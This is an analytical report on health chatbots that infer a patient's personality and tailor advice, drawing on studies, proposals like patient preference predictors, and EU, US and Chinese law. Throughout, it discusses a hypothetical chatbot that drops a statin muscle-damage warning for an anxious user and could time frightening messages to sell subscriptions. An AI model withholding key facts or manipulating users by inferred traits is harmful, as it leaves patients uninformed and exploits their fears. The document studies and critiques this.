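Clinical facts should change some answers. If Alan takes a medicine that interacts with statins, for example, he may need a stronger warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this by having models make small changes to medical cases and answer again. When MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, it gave a different answer about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. This was reasonable because the dose depends on weight. In another case, changing a 24-year-old man to a woman left the answer the same.

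A language model can also answer the same question differently by chance. To see how much users' accounts add to this variation, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts, then compared the answers with repeated runs of the same models without user history. Asked which companies to recommend, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. Across users' accounts, the answers to one medical exam question included all four options.

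The researchers had picked exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently. Differences between the apps and the underlying models may also explain part of the result. Still, a reviewer who typed Ruth's question into a new account might not see the reply she got.

### Swapping only the profile

A profile-swap test can separate these causes. The reviewer runs Ruth's conversation many times with the profile "high in neuroticism", many times with "low in neuroticism", and many times with no profile, keeping the model, the instructions and the medical facts the same. Differences between runs with the same profile are due to chance, and any larger difference between profiles is due to the label.

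The reviewer needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the warning appears in 19 of 20 replies with the "low" profile and 12 of 20 with the "high" one. If the profile made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise only about 2% of the time. With five runs each, a result of five against three could easily be chance. Rare omissions require far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the omission rate from 1% to 3%, the reviewer would need roughly 770 runs with each profile, which is feasible with software but not with human doctors.

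*ConMem* (2026) describes a similar method for stored memories. It compares replies written with and without a particular memory. An AI auditor decides whether the memory changed the reply and labels the effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. Reading too much into a memory counts as a risk, which would include inferring a personality trait from two questions about a mole.

The closest study to a profile-swap test in health looked at advice on quitting smoking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions, each time adding a sentence or two about one of 12 invented users, and ran each combination five times. The users differed in age, expertise and smoking history, but not explicitly in personality.

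All six models named prescription drugs for quitting smoking less often to 16-year-olds than to adults. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Five of the six models also gave fewer key facts to people who claimed expertise than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.2 of the seven facts and experts 2.7. One answer, to a lung specialist who secretly smoked, dwelt on the shame that health workers feel about smoking and included only two of the facts. Because the invented users differed in several ways, the study can't show which difference mattered. A profile-swap test avoids this problem by changing only one thing about the user.

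A system could pass such a test and still treat worriers differently. If the model picks up Ruth's worry from her messages, changing the label may make no difference. A system that leaves the warning out for everyone would also pass.

Scoring is another weak point. Yousefi and colleagues' software searched for words, so it couldn't distinguish a reply that recommended a drug from one that advised against it. A program that searched for "muscle damage" would give full marks to a reply telling Ruth not to worry about it. AI judges can read for meaning, but they are poor at predicting how people will react. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges tried to predict which parts of personalised research reports users would dislike. They did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer.

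A test of first replies is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in longer conversations. In Mishra and colleagues' study of caregivers, most of the bad advice came after the first reply. Since companies keep updating their models, a result may not hold a few months later. Outsiders usually can't run the test, because only the company can change the stored profile. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles and explain how their personalisation works.

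### Who else might see the profile

Ruth has never told the chatbot anything about her mental health, but anyone who saw her personality score could guess at it, because the scores from Wright and colleagues' models also predicted mental health outcomes. If her score were wrong, she could suffer for a problem she doesn't have.

A family doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried that hackers could steal transcripts from a mental health chatbot. A personality profile is even easier to pass on than a transcript, because "high in neuroticism" fits in one field of a medical record. Ruth's clinic might import it with a summary of her questions, and every doctor she saw afterwards could read it. An insurer with access to the record might expect her to claim for depression. An employer that provided the chatbot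 as a staff benefit might use the score to decide who could cope with a stressful job. Data protection law limits some of these uses, but a system that never stored the score would prevent all of them.

### When different treatment is fair

Treating patients differently can be part of good care. Weiss Goitiandia's *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?* describes the philosopher Nicholas Makins's argument that the patient's attitude to risk, not the doctor's, should guide medical decisions. If Ruth would put up with a lot to avoid a small chance of a stroke and Alan wouldn't, they could reasonably make different choices. But a chatbot can ask patients about their attitude to risk, and a neuroticism score is at best a rough guide to it.

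Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor", under which two people should get the same core facts when the medical guidance for them is the same, though the tone and wording can differ. Sometimes the guidance is different. For example, the drugs that the models named less often to teenagers than to adults are not approved in the US for helping adolescents to quit, so part of that gap may be medically appropriate. No such difference justifies giving Ruth fewer warnings about statins than Alan.

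The case is harder if the stereotype is statistically true. Suppose worriers on statins report harmless aches more often than other people, so that one in 200 of their complaints is serious, compared with one in 100 for everyone else. A defender could say that using this fact is no different from using a patient's age, but a doctor can check for muscle damage with a simple blood test, which seems worth doing at either rate. Taking Ruth's pain less seriously because of her personality would save a little time and leave her with the risk, which is discrimination even if the statistics are right.

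A rule based on personality can also disadvantage groups it doesn't mention. Women scored higher than men on neuroticism in Peters and Matz's questionnaires. Suppose the average gap is 0.4 standard deviations and a system softens its warnings for the fifth of patients with the highest scores. If scores follow bell curves, about one woman in four and one man in seven would get softened warnings. People with a history of depression or anxiety would probably get them more often too, and errors in the inferred scores could widen these gaps.

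Giving every patient identical replies isn't always fair. Distrustful patients did worst in Jang and colleagues' simulations, so a chatbot might spend longer checking their understanding to leave them as well informed as other patients.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

The extreme case is a patient who can't make or express a choice. When someone is unconscious, relatives often have to say what she would have wanted, and studies suggest that they guess only slightly better than chance. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014 to help. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and record details such as their age, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from the answers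 of similar people.

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares predicting patients' preferences from statistics with a puzzle from law. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and one company runs 99% of the blue buses in town. Most US courts would not find against the company on that figure alone, because they want evidence about the particular bus. Sharadin then imagines a hospital that overrides a patient's written refusal of a treatment because 99.94% of people like her would want it. Nobody has proposed doing this, but many people would feel that the patient had been wronged even if the prediction was right. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by bare statistics in court should also be troubled by their use in deciding a patient's treatment.

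Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded to such objections in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing the P4, a language model that would be fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records, social media posts or questionnaire answers, ideally with her advance permission. They had not built one. By the time they answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), another team had built a similar prototype using a different kind of machine learning. Its average accuracy reached 70.6%, at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

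In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) argues that giving a patient the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting her autonomy, but that a P4 might still be worthwhile if it honours her identity or relieves her family. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict.

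Marchegiani (2026) presents a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages show what she wanted, her family and doctors would do better to read them, with their dates and context. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, and nobody will be able to tell this from its answer. Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word. Such a tool could miss a preference that shows only across many small choices, which a predictor might detect.

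Fear is a problem for any predictor that learns from what people write. Earp and colleagues agree with one critic that a P4 should reflect a patient's deeper values, and shouldn't rule out an intravenous drug just because she was terrified of needles. A model trained on Ruth's messages from this month would have much more evidence of her fears than of her values.

The best argument for the P4, that nobody can ask the patient, doesn't apply to Ruth. A chatbot that infers from similar people that she would rather not hear about muscle damage is predicting a preference she could state herself.

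### Doctors' unwritten impressions

Defenders of profiling can reply that doctors form impressions of patients too. Ruth's doctor may privately think of her as a worrier and so not mention a side effect, without recording the impression or the omission. Earp and colleagues similarly warn, in discussing the P4, against a double standard that requires a machine to explain its predictions in more detail than a relative would. A written profile can at least be inspected and corrected, and a reviewer can run a swap test on software but not on a doctor's memory.

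This is a good argument for writing profiles down if systems are going to make them anyway. But it holds only if patients can see the whole profile and if correcting it changes the replies. Current products don't guarantee that patients can see everything. OpenAI, for example, warns that its memory summaries may be incomplete. A doctor's impression is also less likely to be passed on to others, and Ruth can change doctors.

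A trait is also harder to correct than a fact. Ruth can say that she has never taken a statin, but she may not know whether she is more neurotic than most people. People in Matšenas and colleagues' study accepted two different profiles of themselves equally readily. Marchegiani's idea of showing the original statements would help. If the profile listed the dated messages behind the label, Ruth could reply that she asked about the mole twice because she was waiting for an appointment.

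## Ways to restrict it, and the law in force

Ruth can correct her profile only if she knows it exists, and most patients will never look for one. Lawmakers, hospitals or the companies that build these systems would therefore have to set limits for her. They have at least five options:

| Restriction | What it would prevent | What patients could lose | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inferring of personality in health care | Wrong labels, leaked profiles and targeting based on either | Help for people who can't or won't describe themselves | Inspect stored profiles and the model's instructions |
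| No changes to substance because of a trait | Missing warnings and altered recommendations | Extra facts chosen to correct a patient's usual mistakes | Run a profile-swap test and check the replies against a list of facts |
| Only traits measured with consent | Secret profiles and many wrong labels | A few minutes, and tailoring for those who can't fill in a questionnaire | Ask for the questionnaire and consent record behind each profile |
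| Disclosure and an off switch | Tailoring that patients would refuse if they knew about it | Very little | Switch it off and see whether the replies change |
| Approval only after trials | Tailoring that is useless or harmful | Years of waiting for something that might help | Have a regulator review the trial before the product goes on sale |

A ban on inferring personality is easy to justify while the inferences are so inaccurate. EU lawmakers had similar doubts about software that infers emotions from faces and voices. *Recital 44* of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory note that precedes its rules, cites such software's limited reliability and the way expressions vary between cultures and even within one person. The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A developer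 could start with the rule "do not make assumptions about the user", which was written for Sparrow, an early Google DeepMind chatbot, and is quoted in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023).

It is hard to decide what counts as inferring a patient's personality. A chatbot should be allowed to slow down when a patient sounds frightened, but a reviewer would struggle to distinguish that from tailoring to the patient's usual manner. A ban only on stored personality labels would be easy to enforce, but developers could evade it easily because a model can tailor its replies without storing a label.

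Protecting the substance of advice avoids this problem, because a reviewer only has to look at the replies. It would also have kept Ruth's warning in the reply while leaving the chatbot free to be gentle. A strict version would stop the system from giving worriers an extra explanation of which aches matter. A factual floor like the one Yousefi and colleagues propose therefore seems better than a ban, because the system could add facts for a patient but never remove them. Neither version would stop manipulation, since a message timed to frighten Ruth at bedtime can contain every required fact.

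Asking patients to consent to a personality questionnaire would make the practice visible to them, and PreVenture, the most successful personality-based health programme, measured traits by questionnaire. But the more accurate profile a questionnaire gives is also more useful to a company that wants to exploit it. A patient might agree to a friendlier tone without expecting the same scores to be used to decide which products she sees, so her consent would have to cover only one stated purpose.

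An off switch places almost no burden on patients and lets those who like tailoring keep it. It would help Ruth very little, since she wouldn't know to use it. Few people change default settings, which is an argument for leaving tailoring off until a patient turns it on. The switch would also have to stop the tailoring, not just delete the label. US lawmakers considered something similar for online platforms in the Filter Bubble Transparency Act of 2021, which would have let people choose a version that used only personal data they had deliberately supplied. Kostick-Quenet notes that it never passed.

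Requiring trials would put the burden of proof on the company, as drug regulation does. But a trial of health outcomes would have to be so large that only the biggest companies could run it, and the model could be obsolete before the trial ended. A regulator could instead ask for a smaller trial of whether patients understand the advice. With about 290 patients in each group, this trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who could recall when to call a doctor.

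### Can style be separated from substance?

A rule that protects substance is useful only if developers can change the style of a response without changing its substance. For their adverts, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of features that every version had to mention. A health company would need a similar list.

The untailored reply to Ruth contains six facts:

- A statin lowers cholesterol.
- It lowers the risk of a heart attack or stroke.
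- Some people get mild muscle aches.
- Blood sugar may rise slightly.
- Serious muscle damage is rare but possible.
- Unexplained muscle pain or weakness is a reason to call a doctor promptly.

The gentle reply that kept its substance includes all six facts on the list, and the one that left out the frightening part includes four. A program could therefore write a plain answer, rewrite it in a gentler style, and have a second model without access to Ruth's profile check the rewrite against the list. If any fact were missing, Ruth would get the plain answer, because even a reply with four of the six facts could leave out the most important one.

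Length is harder to classify because it seems like a matter of style but also affects content. Kostick-Quenet mentions AI scribes that adapt to a doctor's "preferred level of detail", and a less detailed note has fewer facts in it. A patient's request for short answers creates the same conflict, so the company has to decide which facts to keep in the shortest version.

Wording can also steer a patient even when no facts are left out. Suppose a statin would lower Ruth's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 8% to 6%. A chatbot could tell her that it cuts her risk by a quarter, or that it would spare two in every 100 people like her a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Both are true, but the first sounds more impressive. If the system chose between them according to her personality, it would be influencing her decision through wording alone. A careful rule would therefore specify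 how the system presents numbers as well as which facts it includes.

Fixed lists work best for predictable questions, and nobody can write one for every turn of a long conversation. The company could instead require that Ruth's personality never affects how urgently the chatbot tells her to get help when she reports that her thighs are painful and weak. Developers can separate style from substance well enough to protect critical facts and the urgency of advice, but they can't guarantee that two styles will leave patients with the same impression.

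### What researchers have proposed

Kostick-Quenet fears that agreeable AI will hide what clinicians need to know, and wants hospitals, developers and policymakers to limit how far a tool accommodates its users. Hospitals would regularly audit the tool's effects on decisions and patients' health, to check that it hadn't neglected strong predictors of disease in favour of what doctors like to see. Developers would write "design impact statements" explaining how selecting information for engagement or acceptance might leave out something important. They would also document their personalisation settings and find ways to show users critical information that doesn't fit their preferences.

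A hospital audit wouldn't cover Ruth's chatbot, since she uses it at home. Even if it did, it might miss an increase in serious muscle damage because such damage is so rare. A design impact statement is more promising, because it would make the company consider before launch what information the chatbot might leave out if instructed to avoid alarming anxious users. But the company would be assessing its own product, and Kostick-Quenet suggests giving developers incentives to make such disclosures, which is weaker than requiring them.

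Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose "controlled personalisation" for AI systems in general. The system first discards every response that breaks a constraint, such as a requirement not to mislead. It then chooses whichever of the remaining responses best fits the user's preferences. In symbols, if A is the set of possible responses and C₁, C₂ and so on are the constraints that apply, the system chooses

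the a in A with the highest U(a), provided that a satisfies every Cⱼ

where U(a) measures how well response a fits softer preferences such as tone.

This differs from adding up scores. Suppose the gentle reply with the warning gets 6 for comfort and 6 for completeness, and the one without it gets 9 and 4. The reply without the warning has the higher total, 13 to 12. If the warning is a constraint, the system rejects that reply before scoring comfort. When no reply passes, the system should ask a question, admit uncertainty or refer the person to a human.

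Zhou and colleagues think that systems can often adapt safely to low-stakes preferences such as tone, length and terminology. Health information, signs of vulnerability and predictions of emotional state need stronger rules on consent, transparency and deletion, and users should be able to inspect, correct, delete or limit what the system keeps. Ruth's case falls into both categories, because her chatbot used a sensitive inference to adjust its tone. The stricter rules should apply, because the apparently harmless change of tone removed the warning.

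This is a position paper, and its authors did not build or test the system. They acknowledge that broad constraints could make a system refuse harmless requests, and that the component deciding which constraints apply could fail. If that component took Ruth's question for casual curiosity, it might not apply the requirement to include the warning.

*Personalisation within bounds* is more concerned with who should decide. It proposes three tiers, in which nobody can override a tier above their own:

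| Tier | Who sets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable restrictions | The company that supplies the model | Content very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material |
| Optional restrictions and requirements | That company or the one that builds the app | The company's own limits, or things that every answer must include |
| Tailored requirements | The user | The kinds of response she wants, within those limits |

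The maker of Ruth's chatbot could use the middle tier to require the muscle warning in every answer about statins, and her preferences could not remove it. But that tier is optional, so a company that profits from soothing replies could leave the requirement out. An inferred profile also fits badly into the scheme, because the lowest tier is for what users want and Ruth never said she wanted to be spared anything.

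The framework doesn't settle which limits belong in which tier, except for content that is already illegal. It also includes the caveats that regulators will find it hard to audit systems that keep changing and behave differently for every user, and that people with enough skill can run openly available models outside any company's rules. A law could at least make some of the optional requirements compulsory.

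### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The dates most relevant to tailoring are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition at work and in education |
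| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including duties to tell people about some AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one standard had come out that month and the rest were still in development.

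The ban on manipulation has several conditions, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* with the help of guidelines from the European Commission:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something that she otherwise wouldn't have.
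3. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
4. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, but not if the effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. It probably wouldn't cover the missing warning in Ruth's case. A regulator could call a reply that leaves out a known danger deceptive, but serious muscle damage is unlikely for any one patient. The guidelines also consider severity and scale, so the case would be stronger against a chatbot that left the warning out of its replies to millions of people.

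The ban might not cover the frightening bedtime message either, even though it is plainly manipulative, because there would be no significant harm if the statin did Ruth good. Using her fear to sell her an expensive monitoring subscription could be covered, because financial harm counts. The ban does not cover open and accurate appeals to emotion. *Recital 29* also protects ordinary lawful advertising and medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent.

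A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. High neuroticism is not on this list, though an anxiety disorder might count if it amounted to a disability. A company could therefore break this ban by exploiting a patient's anxiety disorder but not by exploiting high neuroticism, even though the two lead to much the same fears. FPF notes that the general ban on manipulation can still cover other vulnerabilities.

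The ban on emotion recognition applies only to workplaces and education, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, so it doesn't cover a patient talking to a health service. The definition in *Recital 18* also covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Ruth's typed messages aren't normally biometric data.

If a system labelled Ruth neurotic from her voice on the phone, she should be told about it. Article 50 of the Act generally requires organisations that use biometric categorisation or emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, and the European Commission's *Recital 16* lists "behavioural or personality traits" among the categories into which biometric systems sort people. Such sorting isn't banned, because the prohibition in *Recital 30* covers only inferences about political opinions, trade union membership,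 religious or philosophical beliefs, race, sex life and sexual orientation. But Ruth was labelled from her typing, so Article 50 doesn't entitle her to be told about the labelling, only that she is dealing with an AI.

How regulators will apply the bans is uncertain. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. About a year after the bans took effect, the first part of FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

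### Data protection law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies much more directly to Ruth's label than to her reply. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including health, preferences and behaviour, and labelling her a worrier clearly fits that definition. The company must tell her how it uses her data. She can ask for a copy of the profile and have inaccurate data corrected.

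Her messages about sleep and a mole are health data, which companies may use only under special conditions, such as explicit consent. It is less clear whether a score of "high in neuroticism" is also health data, because it isn't a diagnosis. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can get this extra protection even if it reveals sensitive information only indirectly. The argument for protecting the score would be strong if a company used it to predict depression, and weaker if the company used it only to choose a tone.

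Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An automated refusal to pay for treatment could count, but a chatbot's answer probably wouldn't, because Ruth still decides whether to take the statin. The GDPR also requires companies to use personal data fairly, which FPF explains rules out unexpected or misleading uses. A regulator could argue that using Ruth's health messages to withhold a warning is both. This fairness requirement is the GDPR's best means of addressing the missing warning, but someone has to discover the omission first.

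### Medical device or wellness product?

If Ruth's chatbot were a medical device, its maker would have to show that it was safe. In the EU, whether it is one depends on the purpose its maker states. Software meant to help prevent, predict or treat disease is a device, but software for general lifestyle and well-being is not. If the maker said that the chatbot helps patients decide about statins, the chatbot would probably need an independent assessment before sale.

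The chatbot would then also be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. Its maker would have to manage foreseeable risks, which should include the risk that tailoring removes a warning. This is the EU rule most likely to apply to the statin example. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 exempts most high-risk systems already on sale by the relevant date, unless the maker later changes their design significantly.

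US law draws a similar line. It excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided the software is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations. This second exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. The Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026.

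Advice to Ruth about a statin is hard to describe as just wellness advice. But the maker's stated purpose matters in the US too, and companies commonly say their chatbots aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. A general assistant can therefore discuss a drug with a patient without the checks required of a regulated device that does the same. This gives companies a reason to promise less, even if patients use the product in the same way.

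### US state laws on therapy and companion chatbots

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for support tasks, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or "detect emotions or mental states". Of these laws, this one comes closest to banning psychological inference in care, though it refers to states rather than traits. It wouldn't cover an answer about statins, but it might apply if the chatbot began treating Ruth's worry about her mole as a therapist would.

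Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care in 2025, including claims that an AI system can provide it. Utah instead allowed mental health chatbots that year, under certain conditions. The chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies are largely barred from targeting or customising advertising based on what users tell them. The advertising rule would limit the sale of a monitoring subscription to a frightened patient, but only on a chatbot that offers something like therapy.

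New York's rules on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's cover systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. California's cover chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Ruth's chatbot already remembers her. If it also began asking, unprompted, how she was feeling, as the designers of personality-adaptive agents recommend, New York's law could apply to it.

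Even then, neither law would restore her warning. Both deal mainly with preventing suicide and reminding people that they aren't talking to a human, and California's adds protections for children.

### Laws that cover psychological profiles

California's consumer privacy law defines personal information to include inferences used to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes". The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences that a company has generated itself. If Ruth lived in California and the company was large enough for the law to apply, she could find out that it had labelled her neurotic and ask for a correction. The law exempts some medical information that other privacy rules already cover.

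Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. If Ruth's label revealed something about her mental health, the company would generally need her consent to collect or share it for anything beyond the service she asked for. Like the GDPR, these laws give patients some control over the profile but don't specify what a medical answer must contain.

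China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also cover algorithms that generate content. They require providers to offer an option that isn't based on users' personal characteristics, and to let users choose or delete the tags that describe those characteristics. Under these rules Ruth could delete the tag "worrier", but she would still have to know that it was affecting her medical advice.

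In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality. The rules would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to step in when either became extreme. A company would therefore have had to assess a patient's emotions to protect her from relying too much on its chatbot, whereas Illinois forbids therapists to delegate that assessment to AI.
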